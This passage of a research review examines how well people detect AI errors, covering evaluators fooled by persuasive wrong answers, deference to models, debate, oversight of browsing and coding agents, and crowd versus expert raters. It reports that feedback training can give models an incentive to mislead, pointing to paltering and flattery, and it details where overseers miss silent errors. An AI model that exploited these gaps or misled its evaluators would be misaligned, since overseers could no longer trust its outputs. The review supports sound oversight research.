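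Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. They did this only for the reward based on Arena votes, and they did not repeat the human study. The software had cut off roughly a third of the programming problem descriptions, but they did not test how much this mattered.

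These faults undermine the claim that ordinary training would produce such misleading models, but they do not change how people responded to the models Wen and colleagues tested. Evaluators with three minutes and a long passage accepted most of the wrong answers, whatever made those answers persuasive. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead. They doubt only that this experiment shows how strong the effect is.

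*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers some further evidence of that incentive. Training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also produced more unverified claims, empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). But an evaluator can be satisfied with an answer without having checked it, so this result is weak evidence about careful judges.

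### Deferring to a model that is usually right

Extra time helps less when the evaluator does not know the subject. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which people knew that a model was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 online workers each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed first, then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered again.

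Participants took a tutorial of about 18 minutes on ways to cross-examine the model, such as clearing the conversation and asking again. They had no training in the subjects, could not search the web, and spent about seven minutes on each question. The researchers gave each person four questions, chosen so that the model's own answer was right on three of them. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model.

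According to the published counts, participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, or 38%. They must have been right on about 82% of the other 576. If rejecting the model's answer counts as an objection, their hit rate was 38% and their false-alarm rate 18%, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.6. At that sensitivity, with a model that is wrong only a quarter of the time, even the ideal response threshold would give an accuracy of about 75%, so participants could not have done noticeably better than the model just by trusting it more or less.

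Deferring to the AI was a reasonable way to get answers right, since someone who copies every answer is right 75% of the time. But it is useless as oversight, because that person catches no errors.

The 38% overstates how well people detected errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together information from several questions, or both. This took skill, but it depends on the model contradicting itself. It would work less well on a model that argues consistently for its wrong answers, as the trained models in Wen and colleagues' experiment did.

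Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it. They moved less towards the model's answer and were right more often when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but Recchia and colleagues' planned analysis found no significant benefit. Offering a £6 bonus also made no significant difference.

These results are less hopeful than those of an earlier experiment. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted a chatbot did better than people or the chatbot alone, on both factual and reading questions. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, participants sent fewer messages when they ended up right than when they ended up wrong (an average of 4.5 versus 5.6, and 3.6 versus 5.8 in a replication). If cross-examination had exposed the chatbot's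 errors, one would expect more messages when participants ended up right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the rest.

Suppose someone knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and otherwise copies a model that is right with probability $m$. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = k + (1-k)\,m, \qquad \text{gain over the model} = k\,(1-m)$$

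If $k$ is 40%, the person gains 16 percentage points over a model that is right 60% of the time, but only 2 points over one that is right 95% of the time. A team that succeeds this way will lose its advantage as models learn what people know.

The message counts do not prove that this happened, because hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern. On reading questions, the number of messages made no difference, so the benefit there may have come from something else.

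### Research that confirms a first belief

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and let them search the web. They selected 106 freelancers who had completed a trial version of the task conscientiously. Few had worked in law or medicine, and the researchers taught them neither subject. Over several weeks, each person answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read an answer from GPT-4 that they knew was probably right, and then researched it for about 20 minutes. Half also received a checklist that GPT-4 had written.

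Participants with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while the GPT-4 answers they were checking were right 75% of the time. Together, the participants did about 1,700 hours of research without improving on those answers. The list may have failed because it was not very good, as experts judged only about 40% of its suggestions likely to help.

On average, people's own research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even in the second wave of the study, when they earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and checking those can make the conclusion look sound. If a chatbot's refund answer names a real regulation and links to the right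 website, a checker who confirms both may become more confident that "always" is correct without having checked it.

Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but not the only one. If the easiest web pages to find were misleading, research would have raised people's confidence in the wrong answer even if they hadn't seen GPT-4's answer. To test this, researchers could compare the participants with people who looked into the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, focusing on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Recchia and colleagues recruited ten such people but report only their overall accuracy, which was 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study, and two scored below 60%.

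An evaluator who reads the AI's answer first loses an independent check on it, as the ten unaided people show. If a person is right 73% of the time and an AI 75%, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 61.5% of two-choice questions and be right on 89% of those. In practice, some questions are hard for both, so the true figure will be lower than 89%. Agreement is good evidence only if the person reached a conclusion independently. An evaluator who starts from the AI's answer may agree with it more often, which makes each agreement weaker evidence that the answer is right.

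### Combining people and AI by confidence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) kept human and AI judgments separate and used each where it was stronger. The Google DeepMind researchers collected 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. They built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, quotes evidence and gives a rating. It does this 50 times, discards badly formatted results and takes the most common rating as its verdict. Its confidence is the share of the remaining results that agree with the verdict.

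The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual online workers and 80.6% for their majority vote. The researchers had not selected the workers for fact-checking skill. The workers could research the sentences online, so they were deliberating, but without specialist training.

People did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. Jain and colleagues therefore used the human judgments for those sentences and the AI's judgments for the other 1,638.

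| Who judges the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on those 280 | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People without assistance, by majority vote | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| People shown the AI's evidence, by majority vote | 84.5% | 91.3% |

The method works because the AI's confidence is informative and because sentences that are hard for the AI are not equally hard for people. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences, so the combined scores are slightly inflated. However, a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

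People cannot correct errors that the AI makes confidently, because they would never see them. The published figures imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences that it kept. These make up about three quarters of the errors that remain in the best combination.

### Showing evidence without a conclusion

Jain and colleagues also tested what an AI assistant should show the people who judge the uncertain sentences. They compared nine kinds of assistance with no assistance, using a different group of about 72 people for each.

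Only one kind of AI assistance significantly improved overall accuracy, raising it from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed people search results and quotations but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people who saw this evidence were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 71.3% without assistance. When the verdict was wrong, they were right 64.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from 61.5% without assistance.

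Showing people the AI's explanation, label and confidence raised their accuracy to 84% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unassisted people when it was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Warnings that the AI could be mistaken did not prevent the losses. People relied on the AI too much even when they saw only its label and confidence score.

Quotations may help evaluators more than explanations do because evaluators have to draw their own conclusions from a quotation. For example, a chatbot might explain why a customer is owed an unconditional refund but leave out the regulation's condition about delays. An evaluator could check that each step of the explanation follows from the last and still miss the condition, but might notice it when reading the regulation itself.

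The case that evidence helps is weaker than these figures make it look. With nine kinds of assistance tested, one could look significant by chance, and the result for evidence ($p = 0.023$) would not pass a strict correction for nine comparisons. The later experiment behind the 84.5% in the table repeated the improvement, but it compared people who had the evidence with unassisted people from the first round, and many of the workers had gained practice in between.

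Much of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3% may have come from that practice. In the final round, unassisted individuals judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1%, and combining their majority votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy. Showing the evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing the AI's full reasoning with its label and confidence now lowered overall accuracy. An organisation whose assistant helps new evaluators should test it again once they have experience.

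### Hearing the opposing argument

An evaluator who hears only one side may not know what is missing. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which a judge either talked to a single adviser or followed a debate like those Irving and Askell proposed. When the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges did worse with the adviser than with the debate. Many of their errors with human advisers happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent in a debate had a reason to point out such evidence, whereas more thinking time would not have revealed it to a judge who never saw it.

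*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares human judges' answers before and after they heard the arguments, so it measures the effect of the arguments rather than of prior training. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while with a single adviser it was roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Some of the rise may be regression to the mean, because the debate judges began well below 50%. Accuracy also rose on related topics, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was not statistically significant.

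Jain and colleagues had less success with a simpler version, in which they showed evaluators one AI-written argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was not. The arguments neither helped nor harmed the evaluators, who may have ignored them. A second argument can stop people from deferring to the first, as it did for some of Recchia and colleagues' participants, but it raises accuracy overall only if it also helps people recognise which argument is right.

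### Checking what an agent did

An AI agent acts on a user's behalf, for example by browsing websites or changing files, so an overseer has to check its sequence of actions as well as its answer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, February 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with such agents. They watched a demonstration but were not trained to find the agent's errors.

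One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it six times. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with a flowchart of its actions and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the designs, so the size of the gap is unreliable. Participants who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the process looked reasonable, but an agent can visit sensible websites in a sensible order and still copy the wrong price.

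For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions and linked each item to the relevant screenshot. Participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary one. They spent about five minutes on each answer and could use the web freely.

| | Ordinary interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
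| Average time when they caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new interface made people faster at finding errors and more confident, but it did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. With 48 judgments for each interface, the 4.2-point difference in accuracy amounts to two judgments. The published averages imply that both involved correct answers that participants wrongly rejected with the ordinary interface. Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, but they felt surer about these mistakes with the new one.

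The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside completed requirements contributed to this confidence. They wrote the list by hand but based it on the agent's own account, so an unmet requirement got a tick if the agent reported meeting it. The explanations in Jain and colleagues' experiments posed a similar problem, because they too gave the evaluator a conclusion to accept.

People are much better at catching visible errors than silent ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people oversee a coding agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed the available checks. The participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, either because they misread evidence of the problem or because they ran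 generic checks that could not expose it. For example, a program that fails only on an empty list will pass every test that uses a non-empty list.

Experienced programmers know that an empty list can break code, but they may still not check for one. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at work. They had the relevant expertise, and 13 had programmed for at least seven years. Most worked at one company, which limits the sample. One developer reported reading and approving every line. Others described four shortcuts: assuming that the agent had followed its plan, treating passed tests as proof that the code was correct, skimming for signs of trouble, and trusting the agent in areas they did not know.

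The interviews record what developers do but don't measure how many errors they miss as a result. Their shortcuts are understandable, because agents write a great deal of code and each correction can change parts that the developer has already reviewed. But each shortcut fails in a predictable way. The students in Wen and colleagues' study also relied on tests, and wrong programs passed them. Developers who trust the agent in unfamiliar areas give up the check where they are least able to notice a mistake. One developer, who had known the programming language Go for about a month, released a feature written in it after reviewing every line and finding that they "looked legit".

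Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed, which is a good precaution only if the agents make different mistakes.

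## Untrained and trained people judging the same outputs

Comparing users' results with trained evaluators' is unfair when the two groups judged different outputs. A fact-checker who misses a quarter of hard errors may well be better at finding errors than a user who misses a tenth of easy ones. Some studies solve this problem by giving both groups the same code, translations, news stories or chatbot answers, though rarely the same amount of time.

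### Programs that voters can run

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Chatbot Arena format to code. A visitor asks for a program, such as a game or a photo gallery, and the site runs two anonymous models' programs side by side. The visitor can click around in both, edit the code and then vote. Both results appear together, so a faster model gains no advantage.

To check the votes, the researchers drew 470 of 4,731 sessions at random and had two programmers with more than five years' experience vote on them too. The programmers had to run all the code and had up to ten minutes per comparison, while the original voters had no time limit.

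| Judges compared | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Original voters and first programmer | 80.4% | 0.61 |
| Original voters and second programmer | 86.0% | 0.72 |
| The two programmers | 83.2% | 0.67 |

The programmers agreed with the voters about as often as they agreed with each other. No answer key exists for these votes, but the three rates are enough for a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose that one program in each pair really is better, and that judges $i$ and $j$ pick it independently with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$. Then

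$$\text{agreement} = p_i\,p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

Solving this for all three pairs gives an accuracy of about 91% for the voters and 87% and 94% for the programmers. These estimates are too high if the judges share errors, because they would then agree on wrong answers. For example, all three might like an attractive web page and overlook the same security hole behind it.

The kappas also imply a chance agreement of about 50%, as expected with two options. The site offers four, including a tie and "both bad", so the figures probably leave out most of the votes without a winner. People may disagree most on those comparisons.

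The original voters were not all untrained, either. Zhuo and colleagues advertised the site in open-source communities and recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience, who received detailed guidelines. The volunteers had to hold conversations of at least two exchanges, and the 4,731 sessions include only such conversations, so the volunteers may account for many of them. The voters had also written the requests and knew what they wanted, while the two programmers had to infer it from the text. The result is good evidence that people who code can judge code they asked for, but it gives little evidence about people who can't program.

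Running the code may help untrained people a great deal. Working out what a program will do by reading it takes training, but once the program runs, anyone can see that photos fail to load or that a button does nothing.

The evidence for this comes from AI judges rather than people. Zhuo and colleagues asked 15 models to predict the votes, first from the code alone and then with screenshots and other results of running it. Thirteen models improved and two got worse. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 62.3% overall, with a larger gain on diagrams, where the result is easy to see (55.0% to 71.8%), than on problem-solving tasks (52.0% to 57.9%). However, the voters had seen the programs run, so the screenshots gave the AI judges more of the information the voters had. That could raise their agreement with the voters even if running the code didn't improve anyone's judgment. A better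 test would have untrained people vote on the same programs with and without running them.

Visitors also interacted with the running program for 30 seconds or less in 72% of the recorded sessions. That is long enough to find a button that does nothing, but usually too short to uncover a silent defect.

### Crowds and professional translators

A bad translation can look perfect if it is fluent and the reader doesn't compare it closely with the original. Researchers noticed early that crowd workers were lenient judges of translation. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) cites a project covering 11 languages in which crowd workers scored machine translations higher than professional translators did and corrected very little.

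In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers and professional translators score the same translations from 0 to 6. The translations came from the 2020 edition of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, and some were by people. For English to German, each passage received one rating from a pool of 276 crowd workers and three from a pool of six professional translators. All the raters were native German speakers. The researchers do not report how long either group took. Their standard of correctness was the work of six other professionals, who marked every error and its severity.

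The crowd's average scores for ten sets of translations ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, and the professionals' from 3.32 to 5.16. Both groups ranked the same two human translations highest, but the crowd gave the worst machine system about 1.5 points more than the professionals did. The crowd was more lenient and distinguished much less between good and bad translations. Careless clicking could explain part of this, since random scores pull the averages closer together.

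The ratings of a third human translation suggest a more systematic error. Linguists had rewritten it as freely as possible while keeping the meaning. The professionals scored it 4.32, well above the best machine system's 3.95. The crowd gave it 5.04, slightly below two of the machine systems. Freitag and colleagues think that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check. If so, a developer who trained a translation model on crowd ratings would teach it to translate word for word, and collecting more of those ratings wouldn't fix the problem.

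These groups differed in almost everything except their native language. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, October 2026) compared groups that were more alike, 35 professional translators and 82 "assessors", who needed no experience or degree in translation. Everyone was a native Russian speaker with advanced English and received the same training in marking errors and grading their severity. The professionals had also passed an editing test and an interview. They took a median of 14 minutes per passage, compared with 5 for the assessors.

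The groups marked errors in 600 English–Russian translations. An error counted as real if another professional had marked it, so the table's results for professionals compare a third expert with two colleagues. The last row comes from WMT's own annotators, who followed simpler instructions. In the 2025 competition, WMT's English–Russian annotators took about 68 seconds per passage.

| Judges | Errors found | Major errors found | Marks that matched an expert's |
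|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 46.8% | 65.3% | 44.3% |
| Assessors, seeing two translations together | 39.3% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| Assessors, seeing one at a time | 31.8% | 49.8% | 46.4% |
| WMT annotators | 12.3% | 26.6% | 61.9% |

The assessors missed more errors than the professionals did, but their marks were just as likely to match an expert's, so they weren't inventing problems. The study can't show whether they missed errors because they lacked professional experience or because they spent about a third as much time. An obvious next experiment would be to give both groups 14 minutes.

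The layout of the task mattered about as much as the choice of people. Assessors found 7.5 percentage points more errors when they saw two translations of the same passage together than when they saw one at a time, and they took slightly less time. The remaining gap between them and the professionals was also 7.5 points. A second translation may help because differences between the two draw attention to phrases that would otherwise seem fine.

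The first row shows that one professional found fewer than half of the errors that another had marked. Many of these were minor matters of fluency, on which experts can reasonably differ, but professionals also missed about a third of the errors a colleague called major. A project that has one expert check each answer takes a similar risk. A combination of three AI models now does better than the professionals by this measure, finding 60.3% of the errors and 82.0% of the major ones. Its marks also matched an expert's slightly more often than the professionals' did.

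### Lay crowds and fact-checkers

Like professional translators, fact-checkers have practice in their work, but much of their advantage comes from looking things up. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared three professional fact-checkers with 1,128 Americans recruited online. Both groups judged articles from a set of 207 that Facebook's software had flagged as candidates for fact-checking.

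The fact-checkers researched the articles and could spend up to 30 minutes on each during their trial assignment. The lay raters read only the headline and opening sentence, did no research and took about 36 seconds per article. The fact-checkers' ratings served as the standard of correctness, although all three gave the same verdict on 49% of articles. The average correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.62.

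When the lay raters knew who had published the article, the average rating from eight of them correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. With 22 raters, the correlation was 0.66, significantly higher than the 0.62 between fact-checkers. At 36 seconds each, 22 raters spend about 13 minutes in total.

This comparison makes the crowd look slightly better than it was, because an average of three fact-checkers' ratings contains less random error than a single fact-checker's rating and is therefore easier to match. A correlation of 0.66 with the average corresponds to about 0.57 with one fact-checker, so the crowd, despite doing no research, was only slightly worse than a fourth professional would probably have been.

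The lay raters did well only as a group, and Allen and colleagues stress that individuals often misjudged headlines. Selecting raters who knew more about politics or tended to think more analytically roughly halved the number needed to match the fact-checkers' agreement with each other, but it made no significant difference once the crowd had 26 members. Selection and averaging seem partly interchangeable, so a developer with plenty of raters gains less from choosing them carefully.

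Averaging people's judgments depends on falsehoods looking suspicious. Most of the headlines were implausible, and many people can sense that an outlandish story from an unfamiliar website is probably wrong. A false refund rule in a polite answer gives no such cue, so averaging wouldn't help.

Averaging also helped with offensive language. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen, 2025) compared groups of five screened crowd workers with three trained experts, the researchers themselves, on whether the same Reddit comments inappropriately targeted a person or group. Crowd workers agreed with each other much less than the experts did (kappa 0.36 against 0.58), but the crowd's majority verdict agreed with the experts' joint verdict at a kappa of 0.58. The researchers had no outside standard of correctness and do not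 report how long the judgments took. Since the experts had written the guidelines, the result mainly shows that five people together can apply someone else's definition fairly well.

Crowd workers may no longer be the cheapest way to get text classified well. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 165 American crowd workers with human coders on this task. The crowd workers agreed with the coders less than the coders agreed with each other, while language models came close to the coders' level.

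### Confident wording and factual errors

Chatbots usually sound equally sure of true and false statements, which could hide errors from people who judge by tone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by giving language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious. Crowd workers marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error. The researchers then carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error and treated their own marks as the expert standard. They do not report how long either group spent on an answer.

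The crowd workers reported too few factual errors overall. They underreported errors most in assertive answers and least in cautious ones. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Hosking and colleagues conclude that crowd workers are less likely to spot errors in assertive text. But they compare overall error rates, which don't separate errors the workers missed from sound answers they wrongly marked. Assertive wording may make workers less willing to mark errors at all, whether or not the errors are real. The effect is much the same for a developer who trains on the ratings, because confident answers get higher scores either way. The researchers also did the expert checking themselves, knowing what they were testing, so outside fact-checkers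 would have been a better standard.

A first impression can affect people's judgment of facts in other ways. In a separate test, crowd workers saw some answers that belonged to a different question. These answers were irrelevant but no less accurate, and the workers were told to judge factual accuracy on its own. They still marked more factual errors in them.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted the errors in the answers, so it is clearer what people missed. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general-knowledge questions correctly or with mistakes, and edited the answers where necessary. One flawed answer recommended managing stress with ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", an invented mixture of yoga and flute-playing. Wu and Aji gave the same instructions to 377 crowd workers and to 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The crowd workers had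 to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice, and the graduates took about two minutes per comparison.

Wu and Aji reported Elo ratings for each type of answer. Converted into chances of winning a comparison, they give the following figures.

| Comparison | Correct answer wins, crowd | Correct answer wins, graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer against several major errors, both about 100 words | 59% | 83% |
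| Correct answer of 50 words against 100 words with several major errors | 42% | 69% |

The crowd preferred a long answer full of major errors to a short correct one. It also rated answers with major factual errors about as highly as answers with poor grammar, whereas the graduates penalized the factual errors much more. The graduates' figures are rough because they judged only 200 pairs, so each of the 12 types of answer appeared in about 33 of them.

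The graduates whom Wu and Aji call experts had no training in fact-checking, and people don't need such training to doubt that ten cups of coffee will calm them down. The crowd workers probably did badly because many didn't read carefully. Paying them for two minutes of attention might have closed much of the gap without any training.

Health answers are a harder test, since a wrong dose can look like a right one. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, three evaluators described as a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert judged the same answers from physicians and a chatbot to 70 questions. Each preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time, but the beginner found false information in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%.

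Choosing the better answer therefore seems to take less expertise than finding what is wrong with the other one. The expert also objected to 17% of the physicians' answers, compared with 6% for the beginner and 7% for the advanced evaluator, so the expert was not necessarily the most accurate. Some of the difference may be because the expert objected more readily. There was only one person at each level, so the difference may also reflect the individuals rather than their expertise.

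None of the three was a lay reader. The evidence on patients is less direct. The review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reports that patients often appreciated the extra detail in AI answers, while physicians in one of the reviewed studies rated a few answers as potentially harmful. To learn whether patients overlook harmful advice, researchers would have to give patients and physicians the same answers, some with planted errors, and the same time to read them.

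### Harms that users notice first

Users sometimes notice problems that specialists have missed. In 2020, Twitter users posted examples in which the site's automatic photo cropping kept white faces and cut out Black ones. Twitter had tested the software for racial bias before release and found none. After the complaints, its researchers ran a larger analysis and found a bias, though a smaller one than the most widely shared examples suggested.

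*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021) uses its title phrase to describe people detecting and investigating a system's harmful behaviour while using it in daily life. It argues that users can do this whatever they know about the underlying algorithm. They know their own situation, so they can recognise a demeaning label for their community or see who is missing from a photograph. A passenger who uses a wheelchair may see immediately that a chatbot's suggested 40-minute connection won't work for them, even if the times are correct and a travel expert would have approved the answer.

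*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) gives a related reason why formal audits miss such harms. Some arise, or become recognisable as harms, only when people use a system in a context the auditors didn't anticipate. More careful auditing won't help much if nobody on the team would have thought of that context.

These cases are weaker evidence than the experiments. Both experts and users had examined the systems involved, but people remember the times users were right. Nobody counts the harms users missed or their mistaken complaints, so we can't calculate a hit rate or false-alarm rate from these cases. Users also vastly outnumber auditors, so some of their success may come from trying the system millions of times rather than from knowing anything the auditors didn't.

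The Twitter case suggests using people's spontaneous reactions to find problems and planned tests to measure them. Users found the pattern, but they chose which photographs to test and which results to share, so their posts couldn't show how large the bias was. Measuring it took a planned comparison of many images.

### Which signal detects which error

Trained people did better in several of these comparisons, but how much better depended on what a judge had to know to notice the error. It takes little knowledge to notice that a program is broken, but noticing a misunderstood request takes the user's knowledge of what they meant, and noticing a mistranslated clause takes a translator's knowledge.

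For three kinds of error, including flattery, no study here compares trained and untrained people on the same outputs. An outsider with a written criterion should judge flattery better than the person being flattered, but the experience of OpenAI's testers with GPT-4o suggests that expertise may not be enough without the right criterion.

Another is delayed harm, which an expert may be able to predict before any user can report it.

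Rare failures are hard to find mainly because it takes so many conversations to see one. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 conversations. An expert who reads 1,000 random conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing a case. If only one affected user in a thousand reports the problem, the developer would need 100 million conversations to expect one report. Specialists who deliberately try to provoke the failure may find it much sooner, if they think of the right situation.

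In this table, "direct" means researchers observed people detecting or missing errors of that type. "Inference" means the entry follows from other findings and has not yet been tested.

| Error type | Signal most likely to detect it | Why | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible malfunction | Users' reactions and votes | Anyone watching can see the failure | Direct: Dissanayake and colleagues' participants readily spotted visible failures in code, and Stiber and colleagues' robot detected errors from people's reactions |
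| Misread intention | The user's next message | The user knows what they meant | Direct: Don-Yehiya and colleagues found corrections of this kind in real conversations. Inference: that trained judges would miss more of these errors |
| Local or personal harm | Reports from affected users, then a formal audit | Users know their own circumstances, and an audit can measure how common the harm is | Direct, from individual cases in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, without detection rates |
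| Confident falsehood | Trained judges with time and sources | Untrained raters tend to trust assertive or detailed answers | Direct: crowds overlooked such errors in the studies by Hosking and colleagues and Wu and Aji. Inference: that training helps more than extra time |
| Subtle technical flaw | Specialists with enough time and a test aimed at the flaw | The output looks sound to anyone who doesn't know where to look | Direct for translation, from Popov and colleagues. Inference for code |
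| Flattery | Outside judges with a written criterion for it | The person being flattered tends to like the answer | Direct: Cheng and colleagues' participants rated flattery higher. Inference: that trained outsiders would catch it |
| Delayed harm | A later report from the user, or a record of the outcome | A reaction at the time can't reflect consequences that haven't happened yet | Inference, partly from signs of regret among Claude users in Sharma and colleagues' study |
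| Rare severe failure | Specialists who try to provoke it, with user reports as a backup | Random samples contain few cases, and most users don't report problems | Inference |

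## Using reactions to direct and stretch expert review

Experts can read only a small share of what a popular chatbot writes. User reactions cover far more of it, but users miss some errors and misjudge others. Developers can use reactions to choose which answers experts read, or use a small number of expert judgments to correct an average of many reactions.

### Reactions as an alarm

Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's answers are faulty, and that a detector of users' reactions has 80% hits and 30% false alarms, slightly better than Xu and colleagues' brain decoder managed in the maze. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 80 of the 100 faulty ones and 2,970 of the 9,900 sound ones. Only 80 of the 3,050 alarms, or 2.6%, are real. For a share $\pi$ of faulty answers, a hit rate $H$ and a false-alarm rate $F$,

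$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}$$

An expert who reads flagged answers will find an error in about one in 38, compared with one in 100 when reading at random. Flagging therefore saves time, but the expert still spends most of the day on sound answers. If half the answers were faulty, 73% of the same detector's flags would be correct, so a test on equal numbers of good and bad answers is a poor guide to how the detector will perform in use.

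A quick second check can remove many of the false alarms before an expert sees them. Stiber and colleagues' robot did this by asking people whether everything was going to plan. The table assumes that an expert needs ten minutes per answer and that the second check takes someone 30 seconds. It also assumes that both checks have the same hit and false-alarm rates, and that their errors are independent.

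| What experts read | Answers read | Errors found | Share with an error | Hours per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 16.7 |
| All alarms | 3,050 | 80 | 2.6% | 6.4 |
| Alarms at a stricter threshold (50% hits, 8.6% false alarms) | 901 | 50 | 5.5% | 3.0 |
| Alarms that pass the second check | 955 | 64 | 6.7% | 2.9 |

The second check more than halves the expert review needed to find each error, but it also discards 16 errors that the first alarm had caught. Raising the detector's threshold instead requires about as much review per error and discards 30.

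Assuming that the two checks are independent is optimistic. A passenger who frowned at the true refund rule may well answer "no" when the chatbot asks whether its answer was right, and the false alarm will then pass both checks. Asking after every alarm would also interrupt users after nearly a third of the chatbot's answers, almost always unnecessarily.

*PremiseCheck* (2026) illustrates the problem. It uses an automatic detector to flag factual errors in reviews of scientific papers. In a simulation where 4.8% of review comments contained such an error, the 5% of comments that the detector rated most suspicious contained errors two to three times as often as random ones, so roughly one flag in seven to ten was right. When GPT-5.5 judged each comment as a whole, its top flags did little better than random picks, even though its AUC was similar to the detector's. AUC measures the whole ranking,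 but a busy expert reads only the top, so developers should compare detectors by the share of real errors among the few outputs that someone will check.

### Errors that set off no alarm

In the example, 20 of the 6,950 answers that the detector did not flag are faulty. If all 20 are the same kind of error, such as a pleasant falsehood that nobody questions, experts who read only flagged answers will never learn that it exists.

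A better detector does not solve this. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error checks on US food benefits, points out that catching every detectable error still leaves the other types undetected. Ordinary review of unflagged cases can still find them. In the simulation, flagged cases got no further ordinary review, so a reviewer's failure to correct a flagged case did more damage than a missed flag.

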